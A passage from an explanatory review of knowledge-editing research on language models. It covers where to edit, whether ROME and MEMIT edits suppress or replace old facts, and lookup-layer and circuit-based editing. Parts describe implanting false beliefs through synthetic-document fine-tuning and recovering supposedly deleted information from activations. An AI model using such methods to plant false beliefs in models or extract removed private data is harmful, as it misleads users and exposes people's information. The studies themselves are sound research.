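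But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit. Where a probe is inaccurate, the calculated direction may be poor too, so the random heads may have received bad edits. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads by training a small weight update, restricted to those heads, to make truthful answers more likely relative to false ones. With these edits, random sets of heads often did as well as the selected set. Both came close to the result of updating the attention output matrices in every layer, which the researchers treated as the best achievable.

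They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as updating every layer, and probes were inaccurate at all five heads. Because edits worked at several heads, success at a single head did not identify a unique location.

The other 19 heads did not do as well, so the choice of site still affected the result. Truthfulness is also a broad behavior, and there may be more ways to change it than to change one fact. The heads selected by probing kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than by what it writes. Still, the experiment shows that when sites are compared, one can look unimportant because the edit there was poor.

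### One good layer for every fact

If edits work at many layers, an editor may be able to use the same layer every time. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much accuracy this would lose. They edited each fact at every layer with the repaired version of ROME and recorded the best result. They also found the single layer with the best average for the whole dataset, which they call a golden layer. They measured rewrite accuracy, the percentage of tokens in the new answer that the edited model predicts correctly.

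| Model | CounterFact, best layer for each fact | CounterFact, one layer for all | WikiBio, best layer for each fact | WikiBio, one layer for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.00 | 98.71 | 88.97 | 82.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100.00 | 99.95 | 100.00 | 99.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.00 | 100.00 | 92.96 | 85.38 |

The results for each fact's best layer are an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layer after seeing how every edit turned out. On CounterFact, a perfect localization method could therefore beat one fixed layer by at most 1.3 points. On WikiBio, which has much longer prompts, the possible gain was 6 to 8 points in two of the models. Across five datasets and three models, most of the differences were statistically significant, but they were usually small.

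This limit applies only to the score for answering the edited prompt, which is again close to its maximum. The best layer was often different for other measures. The table shows the best fixed layer for each measure on zsRE, with layers numbered from 0.

| Measure | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Paraphrases | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Unrelated questions | 47 | 3 | 11 |
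| Consequences of the new fact | 29 | 12 | 22 |

In GPT-2 XL, edits to the last layer preserved unrelated answers best, but an edit at the subject does almost nothing there. Anyone looking for the best layer to edit therefore has to decide first whether changing the fact or preserving unrelated answers matters more.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also proposed a shortcut based on gradients. For each layer, they calculate the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that layer's weights, once for the old answer and once for the new one. They then sum the dot products of these two gradients over a sample of facts, typically about 100. The total is high when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. The method needs no trial edits and was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. In GPT-2 XL, the layers it chose beat those chosen by averaged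 causal tracing by about 2 percent on a combined score.

In GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy on zsRE was 98.5 percent at the layer chosen by gradients and 85.4 percent at random layers. The gap was wider on paraphrases (81.5 against 59.2 percent). In Llama 2, random layers were only half a point worse on the edited prompt but almost nine points worse on paraphrases. The random baseline averaged just three layers per model, so one bad layer could lower it a lot. In a further comparison, averaged causal tracing also did better than random choice. Tracing may therefore help find a reasonable layer for a model, even though it does not help choose the layer for a particular fact.

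A good layer for one method may not suit another. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B new facts by training small additions to its weights in only a quarter of its layers. Late layers worked best for facts and early layers worked poorly, though training all the layers did better than training any one region. Early layers were best for learning a new word for a familiar concept. The model learned from many examples, whereas ROME replaces an old fact with a single edit, so these results do not contradict the success of edits in early and middle layers. But they make it unlikely that a model has one best place for every change.

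### Choosing layers for each edit

Some newer methods still choose layers separately for each edit. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one network to select half of the candidate layers and another to generate the weight changes. They compared the learned choice of layers with a random one over 8,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B.

Choosing layers at random installed new answers nearly as often as the learned choice, with 81.0 percent success against 82.1 percent. But after the edits, the model answered only 30.3 percent of unrelated questions correctly with random layers and 48.4 percent with the learned choice, compared with 38.6 percent before editing. Choosing random layers during training as well as editing raised the score on unrelated questions only to 33.6 percent. Testing only the new answers would have missed nearly all of the difference between random and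 learned layers.

The network's choice of layers depended only partly on the fact being edited. It included layer 13 for more than 88 percent of 2,000 facts, whereas random selection would include it about half the time. Its other choices varied somewhat by subject. It tended to select layers 20 and 24 for questions about music and layers 14 and 15 for questions about disease, although this comparison covered only 32 facts. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with always editing the layers it chose most often, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting to each fact. They trained the network to make edits succeed with little damage, so its choices are not evidence of where the model stored the facts.

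The clearest gain from choosing layers separately for each edit comes from a model that takes images as well as text. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared this method with editing the last three layers and with editing layers chosen by causal tracing. On questions logically related to the edited fact, the model scored 76.3 percent when layers were chosen for each edit, 75.0 percent with causal tracing, and 70.9 percent with the last three layers. On rewordings of the edited question, choosing layers for each edit did worst, at 91.1 percent compared with about 93 percent for the other two.

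This suggests that choosing the right layers can help an edit carry over to facts that follow from it, but most of the gain came from avoiding the last three layers. Gu and colleagues did not compare against random layers. Their method also selects the MLP layers that, before the edit, most increase the probability of the new answer. It may be easier to add the new answer in those layers, but they need not be where the model stored the old one.

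Locating each fact is largely unnecessary for changing the answer to a simple prompt, because an editor can use one good layer for different facts. The editor can find that layer by testing edits on a sample of facts, without knowing where the model stores any of them. The choice of layer makes more difference to whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and consequences, and whether it damages other knowledge, so it is less clear that locating each fact is unnecessary for these purposes. To show that it helps, researchers would have to compare edits at the traced locations with edits at the best fixed layers, changing the same number of weights in both cases. Supporters of editing the lookup stage can also argue that the right site may matter most for removing an old fact.

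## Whether an edit replaces a fact or suppresses it

An edit replaces a fact if the model's weights no longer lead to the old answer by any route, and suppresses it if the model still encodes the old answer but the edit keeps it from reaching the output. If a successful edit changes the location of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, the model answers "Glasgow" in both cases, and the usual scores are the same.

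The two possibilities predict different things when researchers look further.

| What researchers do | If the edit replaced the fact | If the edit suppressed the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Disable part of the edit | The model loses "Glasgow" but does not favor "Ankara" | "Ankara" comes back |
| Examine the middle layers | "Ankara" is no more prominent than other cities | "Ankara" is prominent and then fades |
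| Ask the question in an unusual context | Any wrong answers vary | Wrong answers tend to be "Ankara" |

The difference matters for trust because a suppressed fact can return when something interferes with the edit, such as an unusual prompt or further training. A model that still encodes "Ankara" may also use it to infer related facts, for example which country the university is in.

Suppression is much easier to demonstrate than replacement, because to show that an edit replaced a fact, researchers would have to rule out every way the old answer could return.

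### One mask for thousands of edits

The most direct evidence of suppression comes from *One Mask to Rule Them All*, which tested ROME and MEMIT edits in three models. The researchers trained a single mask, which sets some of the edited weights to zero, on 3,000 separate ROME edits covering ten types of relation, then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on another 1,000 edits.

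The mask was trained to make the old object more probable than the new one while zeroing few weights and keeping the model's output close to the unedited model's. The table gives the results on unseen edits.

| Method and model | Weights zeroed in the layer | Edits reversed | Top prediction same as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
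| ROME, Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old object in at most 7.2 percent of cases, and usually in under 2 percent. The mask did not badly damage the models. ROME edits had raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama 3.2, the masks raised perplexity slightly.

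The specific old answers must come from the model and not from the mask, even though the researchers trained the mask to favor old answers. A mask records only which weights to switch off, and one pattern of zeros cannot hold the locations of 1,700 different subjects. The ROME masks also worked on ten types of relation that were missing from training, reversing 77 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama 3.2.

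The training could still have produced a general bias toward true answers. An edit counts as reversed when the old object is more probable than the new one, and unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the true object in only about 78 percent of CounterFact records. The mask's 82 percent is therefore about what undoing the edits completely would produce, or perhaps slightly more. The model can also give a wrong answer after an edit is reversed. In a sample of 1,000 facts, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the old object an average probability of only 0.045. The last column of the table is a stricter measure because the model must return to the prediction it made before the edit, right or wrong.

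The researchers also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that ROME needs the masked weights. That is a reasonable reading, but masking other weights in the same layer might also have lowered the success rate. The paper reports no test with a random mask of the same size, which would have shown how much of the drop came from these particular weights. More than a third of the edits still succeeded, so ROME can sometimes work without the masked weights.

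### Where the old answer comes back from

The mask shows that the old answer survived somewhere in the model, but not where. It could have survived in the edited matrix itself, because ROME adds its update to the existing weights and the old numbers remain part of the sum. In the two-neuron example used earlier to derive ROME, the edited matrix is

[[1.2, 0.8], [0, 1]]

and it returns (2, 1) for the key (1, 1). Setting only the 0.8 to zero makes the layer return (1.2, 1), which is close to the original output of (1, 1). One zero out of four weights undoes most of the edit, and no other layer has to help.

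In the real GPT-2 XL mask, only 18 percent of the zeroed weights were among those that ROME had changed a lot. The zeros were concentrated in a few of the layer's 1,600 output dimensions, one of which lost 74.6 percent of its weights. This looks more like blocking a channel that many edits use than subtracting the edits. Some sharing is expected because the same matrix C helps determine how every ROME edit to a layer spreads its changes.

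The old answer could also come from layers that the edit did not change. ROME requires the edited layer to return exactly the new value v for the subject's key. If that layer had been the only source of "Ankara", the edit would have come close to replacing the fact for that key, although v may keep part of the old output because the search for v starts from that output. But Hochman and colleagues found that most facts they tested could be processed along more than one path.

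A comparison in *One Mask to Rule Them All* supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed weights from the edited matrix in large blocks instead of choosing them individually, and had to remove 90 to 100 percent of the matrix before 90 percent of the edits reversed. Where they removed weights by setting them to zero, the models apparently preferred the old answer with almost nothing left of the edited matrix. If so, other layers must have supplied that preference.

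*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) identifies deeper MLP layers as one place where an old fact may remain after an edit. The model retrieves a fact at the subject using shallow MLP layers when a question asks for it directly, but at the last token using deeper ones when the fact is an unstated step in a longer chain of reasoning. Existing methods edit only the shallow layers. PMET, a locate-then-edit method, accordingly did much better when the edited fact was the explicit first step than when it was an implicit later one.

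The remedy depends on where the old answer remains. If it is still in the edited matrix, the editor may have chosen the right site and needs a method that overwrites more thoroughly. If it is stored elsewhere, even a perfect edit to that matrix would leave it in the model.

### How the new answer reaches the output

*One Mask to Rule Them All* also proposes a mechanism for suppression, called overattention, in which the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal and later attention layers attend to it so much that the old fact doesn't reach the output. To test this, the researchers measured how much each layer adds to the logit of an answer in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added about 0.13 to the logit of the original answer before a ROME edit and 4.55 to the logit of the new answer after it, 35 times as much. Later attention layers also added far more than before.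 In Llama 3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21.

Later MLP layers changed much less, and the researchers infer that these layers still process the original knowledge. With the mask in place, the jump in attention disappeared, while the MLP contributions stayed close to those of the unedited model. Nobody had trained the mask to reduce attention, so this result links the mask to the attention effect.

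However, these figures measure what attention layers add to the output, not how much they attend to the subject. Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the subject, whose vector would add 1 to the logit of "Glasgow" if copied in full. The head adds 0.2. If an edit makes that signal ten times as strong, the head adds 2 without attending to the subject any more than before. The paper cites separate research that found excessive attention scores on edited subjects, so the name may be right, but a stronger signal would explain the paper's own figures equally well.

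Another problem with the evidence from Llama 3.2 is that neither the old answer before editing nor the new answer after editing was nearly probable enough to be the model's usual answer. The average probability was 0.00002 for the old answer and about 0.0002 for the new one. The paper treats this only as the same pattern at lower values.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, reached a similar picture by another method. For each attention and MLP layer, they calculated how much its output c changes the log-probability of an answer y when added to the residual stream h:

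contribution = log P(y | h + c) − log P(y | h)

They then compared these contributions before and after editing, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of four methods in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The methods were ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer. Attention and MLP layers in the middle of the network both worked against the old one.

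Both papers find that later attention layers carry the new answer to the output, but they differ on the MLP layers. Cao and colleagues found that these layers help suppress the old answer, while *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports that they work much as they did before the edit. Cao and colleagues also found that the MLP layers gave the new answer modest support in Llama 2 but hardly any in GPT-2 XL.

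Their attribution method only observes the model, but in a second experiment they changed activations in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL while leaving the weights alone. Changing the attention outputs installed the new answer in 98 percent of 120 CounterFact cases, and changing the MLP outputs did so in 3 percent.

None of this shows whether an edit replaces the old fact or suppresses it. Attention normally moves an attribute from the subject to the end of the prompt, so it would have to move a new fact written at the subject even if the old one were gone. A stronger reason is that in-context editing, which doesn't change the weights, produced a broadly similar pattern. A model can therefore show this pattern while the old fact is fully intact.

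### Edited models that go back to the old answer

If an edit suppresses a fact rather than replacing it, the old answer should also sometimes reappear in what the model writes. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when other text precedes the prompt. They tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B and most of them on two Qwen 2.5 models. In one setting with Llama 3, the old answer returned in 73 percent of cases after AlphaEdit, 70 percent after PMET, 55 percent after ROME and 53 percent after MEMIT. The same edits had succeeded on 95 to 100 percent of plain prompts.

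These percentages overstate how often edits fail in general. To build the test set, Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted. The figures show that the problem affects many methods, including ones not used to select the cases, but they do not show how common it is.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the reversal. At the last subject token, the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers, but the old answer still ranked below it there. This makes sense because text before the subject changes the key that retrieves ROME's new value. The old answer appeared later, when certain attention heads brought it to the end of the prompt. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, switching off the most prominent of these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57 to 36 percent but raised the new answer's only from 16 to 21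 percent, so the heads explain only part of the reversal.

Xie and colleagues say that these heads hold the original knowledge. But all three types of added text mentioned or described the old answer, so a simpler possibility is that the heads copied it from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights. Repeating the experiment with text about some other wrong answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

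Copying is less of a concern in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) because some of the questions asked about the fact directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how often an edited model states the new fact, then denies it and returns to the old one. For instance, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model might write that the tower is in Rome and then correct itself to Paris. Across five editing methods, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 4.1 to 29.3 percent of answers to direct questions. When they included questions that offered both answers, the rate was close to 30 percent for AlphaEdit and as high as 47.3 percent for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning.

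For comparison, the researchers made an unedited Qwen 2.5 7B begin its reply with the new fact and then continue freely. It contradicted itself 95.6 percent of the time. That is roughly what to expect when the old fact is untouched, so the edits evidently did more than force a few words into the reply. But when they gave the unedited model a story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the tower, the rate fell to 6.6 percent. The weights were the same in both cases, so a model can stop contradicting itself while keeping the old fact.

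Li and colleagues propose training the model to reason as if it had read such a story, which lowered the rate to as little as 1.8 percent. The same caution applies to this method, because a model that has learned why the tower moved should still retain the fact that it used to be in Paris. The method can therefore succeed without replacing the original fact.

Cao and colleagues found much the same with prompts that cast doubt on the new answer. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL still gave the new answer in 36 percent of cases with one kind of prompt and 7 percent with another. With their own method, which leaves the weights unchanged, it gave the new answer every time.

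### Traces in the middle layers

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used ROME or MEMIT to edit facts that GPT-J knew so that it would no longer give the answers, then looked for those answers inside the model. They counted a deletion as incomplete if the answer was among 20 candidates drawn from the model. By this measure, they could still recover the answer from the intermediate layers for up to 38 percent of the facts in their main test. With MEMIT on the zsRE dataset, the figure was as high as 89 percent.

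They also tested edits that install a false answer, which is the usual use of ROME. On CounterFact, the old answer was among the candidates drawn from the intermediate layers for about 99 percent of facts. On zsRE, the figure was between 21 and 45 percent after ROME edits and between 81 and 90 percent after MEMIT edits.

Some of these traces may not come from the particular fact. Chughtai and colleagues found that when a question asks for a country, parts of a model promote many countries, whatever the subject. If "Spain" is among 20 candidates, the model may still store the university's location, or it may only be promoting countries in general. CounterFact's false answers are of the same type as the true ones, which may be why the figure for that dataset is so high. Counting how often the right answer appears for facts the model never learned would test this.

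Patil and colleagues reduced the traces an edit leaves by designing it to remove the answer from intermediate layers as well as from the output. The share of facts with usable traces fell from 38 to 2.4 percent, with no further damage to the model's other knowledge. The edit was optimized against those traces, but rewording the question still produced the answer for 28 percent of CounterFact facts.

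### Damage to related facts

Besides replacing or suppressing a single fact, an edit can disturb the way a model represents a whole family of facts. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on an artificial world of 2,048 entities. The entities form three different rings, and each fact identifies the entity one to four places from another in a given direction. Moving one entity contradicts many other facts about the ring, as changing the month after January would contradict the rest of the calendar.

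The trained model arranged its internal representations in rings too. To measure how far an edit distorts them, Nishi and colleagues list the distances between all pairs of entities before the edit (D) and after it (D*), and calculate

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

Suppose three entities lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, so the distances between them are 1, 1 and 2. If an edit moves the last one to position 4, the distances become 1, 3 and 4. R is then √8 / √6, or about 1.15. An R of zero means that nothing has moved.

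The researchers used ROME to replace correct facts with false ones. When the new answer was one place from the old one on the ring, R averaged about 1.8, and accuracy on facts the editor was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 percentage points. At two places, R was above 20 and accuracy fell by 67 points. At four places, R reached about 28 and accuracy fell by 75 points. Edits that corrected the model's mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

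The likely reason, based on ROME's formula, is that a more distant answer needs a larger update, which also shifts any entity whose key overlaps with the edited one. In a ring of closely related entities, many keys probably overlap.

Nishi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the distortion causes the loss, and a tiny model of an artificial world may exaggerate the effect. They found a similar trend in Llama 3 8B when they used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months. The larger the error, the more distorted the ring of months became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

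This kind of distortion makes a missing answer harder to interpret. If the model no longer answers "Ankara" after an edit, the edit may have replaced the fact cleanly, or it may have damaged everything the model knew about Turkish universities.

### The closest any edit has come to replacement

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which doesn't require choosing a location in the model, is the best candidate for replacing a fact rather than suppressing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with ordinary web text.

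The fine-tuned model used the false claim in related tasks, and usually kept asserting it when told to examine its beliefs or when another model argued against it. AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests. Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones and applied it to the edited models. After fine-tuning, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd claims.

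Replacement predicts this result, but convincing instructions in the prompt passed the same probe without changing any weights. The researchers therefore designed a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to find anything that distinguished the false ones from true statements. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before.

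For the later events, the model had little or no existing fact to replace. The three earlier ones contradicted its training data, so they come closest to replacement in any of these experiments. Even there, a probe that finds no difference between an implanted claim and a true one doesn't show that the original fact is gone. Slocum and colleagues say they measured how deeply a model holds the new claim, not whether someone could extract the old one.

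There is good evidence that most ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B suppress facts, since a single mask reversed between 68 and 82 percent of unseen edits. The remaining edits may have replaced facts, or the mask may have missed whatever kept them in effect. The traces in GPT-J are weaker evidence of suppression. For AlphaEdit and ordinary fine-tuning, the evidence is mostly behavioral because the mask experiments did not cover them. Nobody has shown that any edit replaced a fact.

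## Edits aimed at the lookup stage or at a whole circuit

Most ROME and MEMIT edits seem to leave the old fact somewhere in the model. Guo and colleagues hoped to avoid this by editing the MLP layers that look up a fact. Their experiments are the strongest evidence that choosing the right location makes an edit more thorough.

### Finding the lookup layers

The experiments compared two approaches to localization on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, ranks components by how much they affect the answer. The other approach divides recall into steps, then looks for the components that carry out one of them, in this case the lookup.

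The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the activations, using a set of 1,567 athletes. The probes' accuracy rose fastest across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, so these layers should be adding the sport to the athlete's representation. The researchers edited only the MLPs in these layers, although they also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represented the sport.

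Such a probe needs a small number of possible answers, which CounterFact doesn't have. For CounterFact, they used path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves every other connection alone. They applied it in two steps:

1. They corrupted the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the output. The components with the largest effects formed the extraction mechanism.
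2. They corrupted the paths from each MLP to the extraction mechanism. The MLPs that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02 formed the lookup set.

Suppose an MLP in layer 5 adds "Seattle" at the last token of "Space Needle", and an attention head in layer 20 copies it to the end of the prompt. The first step finds the head, and the second finds the MLP whose output the head copies. Causal tracing might give both a high score without showing that one adds the fact and the other copies it.

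The two approaches often chose different weights. For 16 CounterFact facts, the components chosen by causal tracing contained 36 percent of the weights in the lookup layers, and those chosen by attribution patching contained 9 percent. Both methods favored late MLP layers in Gemma-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B causal tracing also chose some of the early lookup layers.

### Asking the same question in another format

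Guo and colleagues edited 16 or 64 facts at once by fine-tuning only the selected components. The training objective rewarded the new answers, the correct answers to other facts, and good predictions of ordinary text. In the main athlete task, the new answer for each edited athlete was one of the two wrong sports.

On the prompts used for training, edits to different sets of components worked about equally well. They differed when the researchers asked for the same facts in multiple-choice questions. On the athlete task, models with edited lookup layers were over 40 percentage points more likely to choose the new sport than models edited anywhere else. On CounterFact, lookup edits also carried over best to multiple choice and did slightly less damage to neighboring facts.

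Editing the lookup layers had a smaller advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when the task was to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, where higher scores are better.

| Weights trained | Basketball, usual prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
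| Entire model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

Guessing among the four sports offered would give 25 percent. With attribution patching, the model stopped giving the answer to the usual prompt but still chose it most of the time in the multiple-choice format. Training the entire model avoided most of this problem. Compared with no localization, output tracing therefore did much worse here, and lookup localization did only somewhat better.

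The random components are a weak baseline because training them did not remove the answer even from the usual prompt. The researchers tuned the training settings for three sets of components and reused them for the others, which may have disadvantaged the random set.

### Relearning and probing

For their relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. If the model no longer stores anything about Tim Duncan's sport, learning the correct sports of other athletes shouldn't restore that fact. They retrained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small trainable update to each weight matrix.

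After edits guided by causal tracing, retraining on half of the facts recovered as much as 63 percent of the other half, compared with only about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the models edited using causal tracing had recovered real information, while the lookup-edited models still gave wrong sports more often than guessing would.

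This comparison supports lookup editing over causal tracing, but it is much weaker evidence that editing requires localization. Training the entire model, all the MLPs or random components gave results that the paper calls competitive with lookup editing. The test was also small, since editing facts about 16 athletes leaves eight for the final questions.

The result also rests on one task. On CounterFact, no method let the model relearn more than 7 percent of the facts, so the test could hardly distinguish between locations. When the researchers had changed every athlete in a sport, all the models relearned everything. This doesn't distinguish between locations either, because a model that learns that half of the athletes play basketball can generalize to the rest.

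The researchers also trained probes on athletes whose facts had not been edited and applied them to athletes whose facts had. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes could detect the old sport almost perfectly in some early layers. After lookup edits, the probes detected the old sport less often and the new one in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training the entire model, all the MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as lookup edits.

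Part of the difference between lookup editing and output tracing follows from the order of the layers. An edit to a late layer cannot change the activations in earlier ones, so the old sport stays readable there. That is a weakness if an attacker can read the activations. But the researchers chose the lookup layers because probes could increasingly read the sport there, so the same kind of probe was likely to show a large change after an edit. The probes also covered only three sports.

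### Why this is compatible with the negative result on tracing

Hase and colleagues found that a fact's traced location did not predict where an edit would work. The two studies differ in four ways that affect the comparison.

| | Hase and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Causal tracing | Probes or path patching, compared with output tracing |
| Editing | Mainly ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers | Fine-tuning of selected components on 16 or 64 facts |
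| Site | Traced separately for each fact | One set of components for a group of facts |
| Outcome | Probability of the intended answer | Also multiple choice, relearning and probes |

Guo and colleagues found that editing the components selected by causal tracing was often no better than updating the entire model, and sometimes worse. They also found little difference between edit locations on the usual prompts, so testing only on those would have given them little reason to recommend editing the lookup layers.

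The positive result came from editing layers that look up athletes' sports in general, without locating each athlete's sport separately. It therefore supports knowing which layers look up a type of fact, but it does not show that locating each fact helps an editor.

The number of facts being edited may also matter. *Behemoth* (2026) used models trained on synthetic data and found that the best layers to fine-tune for changing one fact were not the best for changing ten. Editors can also look for good layers without first identifying a mechanism. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) chose where to fine-tune by comparing results at different positions, and reports that the resulting method scaled to 100,000 edits and to models with 72 billion parameters.

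ROME and MEMIT edit early or middle MLP layers, so choosing those layers is not enough to prevent suppression. But these methods change only the output matrices, using calculated updates, whereas fine-tuning can change all the weights in the selected MLPs. Guo and colleagues did not test ROME or MEMIT at their lookup sites, so their experiments don't separate the effect of the location from that of the editing method.

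### Models whose storage site is known

Probes and path patching can only estimate where a model stores something. For *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore built models in which they controlled the location. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licenses of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's information update only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could update all the weights.

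They then tried to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three. In one method, which they call the oracle, they trained only the weights at the true site, making the unwanted answers less likely and the others more likely. They compared the oracle with AlphaEdit and two unlearning methods, MemFlex and SimNPO. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change, and SimNPO trains without choosing a location.

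They scored precision by how well a method's changes distinguished weights inside the true site from weights outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

| Method | Precision of location | Share of the forgotten address still produced |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% |
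| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% |

Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other people's information, then asked them for each forgotten item 200 times. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle, although it had barely targeted the right weights. Resisting this attack therefore did not require knowing where the information was stored.

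But SimNPO did more damage elsewhere. It lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5. The oracle and SimNPO also use different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference. Running the oracle's objective on an equal number of randomly chosen weights would have been a fairer comparison.

The oracle's side effects may also be low because the researchers built the models with the information to forget and the information to keep in separate weights. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the effect of separation directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, each with a different degree of separation between biology and other subjects, then applied three unlearning methods without specifying where the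 biology was stored. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage to other subjects under two of the methods, and about three-quarters as much under the third. The special training may have changed other properties of the models, but the result suggests that a known site is easier to edit without side effects if it holds few other facts.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) more directly challenge choosing an edit by where the fact is stored. They taught models synthetic facts through known sets of parameters, and built a score that identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981 on the same kind of scale as above). Yet the storage site matched the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts, no better than chance. A LoRA update gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

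They propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the planned update instead. For each group of weights, their score is

(predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / predicted nonspecific change

A group of weights scores highly if changing it should remove the target without affecting much else. The best groups depended on the training objective. Even for two closely related objectives, only about 14 percent of the groups chosen for either were chosen for both (the Jaccard overlap). Where a fact is stored doesn't depend on how someone later tries to remove it, so storage location alone cannot determine which weights are best to change.

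These results are compatible with the oracle's success. Qian and colleagues judged the interventions by how much the model forgot and how much its other behavior degraded, whereas the oracle's clearest advantage was that its removals were harder to reverse. The best site for changing an answer may not be the best one for preventing the old answer's return.

### Editing a circuit for multi-step questions

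An editor may also want the model to use a new fact in further reasoning. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to London, the model should be able to name the river that runs through the tower's city. Changing the lookup layers might not be enough if other components have to carry "London" into the second step.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) edits the circuit that answers the whole question. Its method, MCircKE, starts with two prompts, one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship and the other about the head of state of Lionel Messi's. It scores each connection in the model with integrated gradients, the technique Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, averaging the gradients over five points on the path between the two prompts. MCircKE keeps the few thousand connections with the largest scores, positive or negative,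 as the circuit. It then trains LoRA updates on the single edited fact, changing only the circuit's weight matrices.

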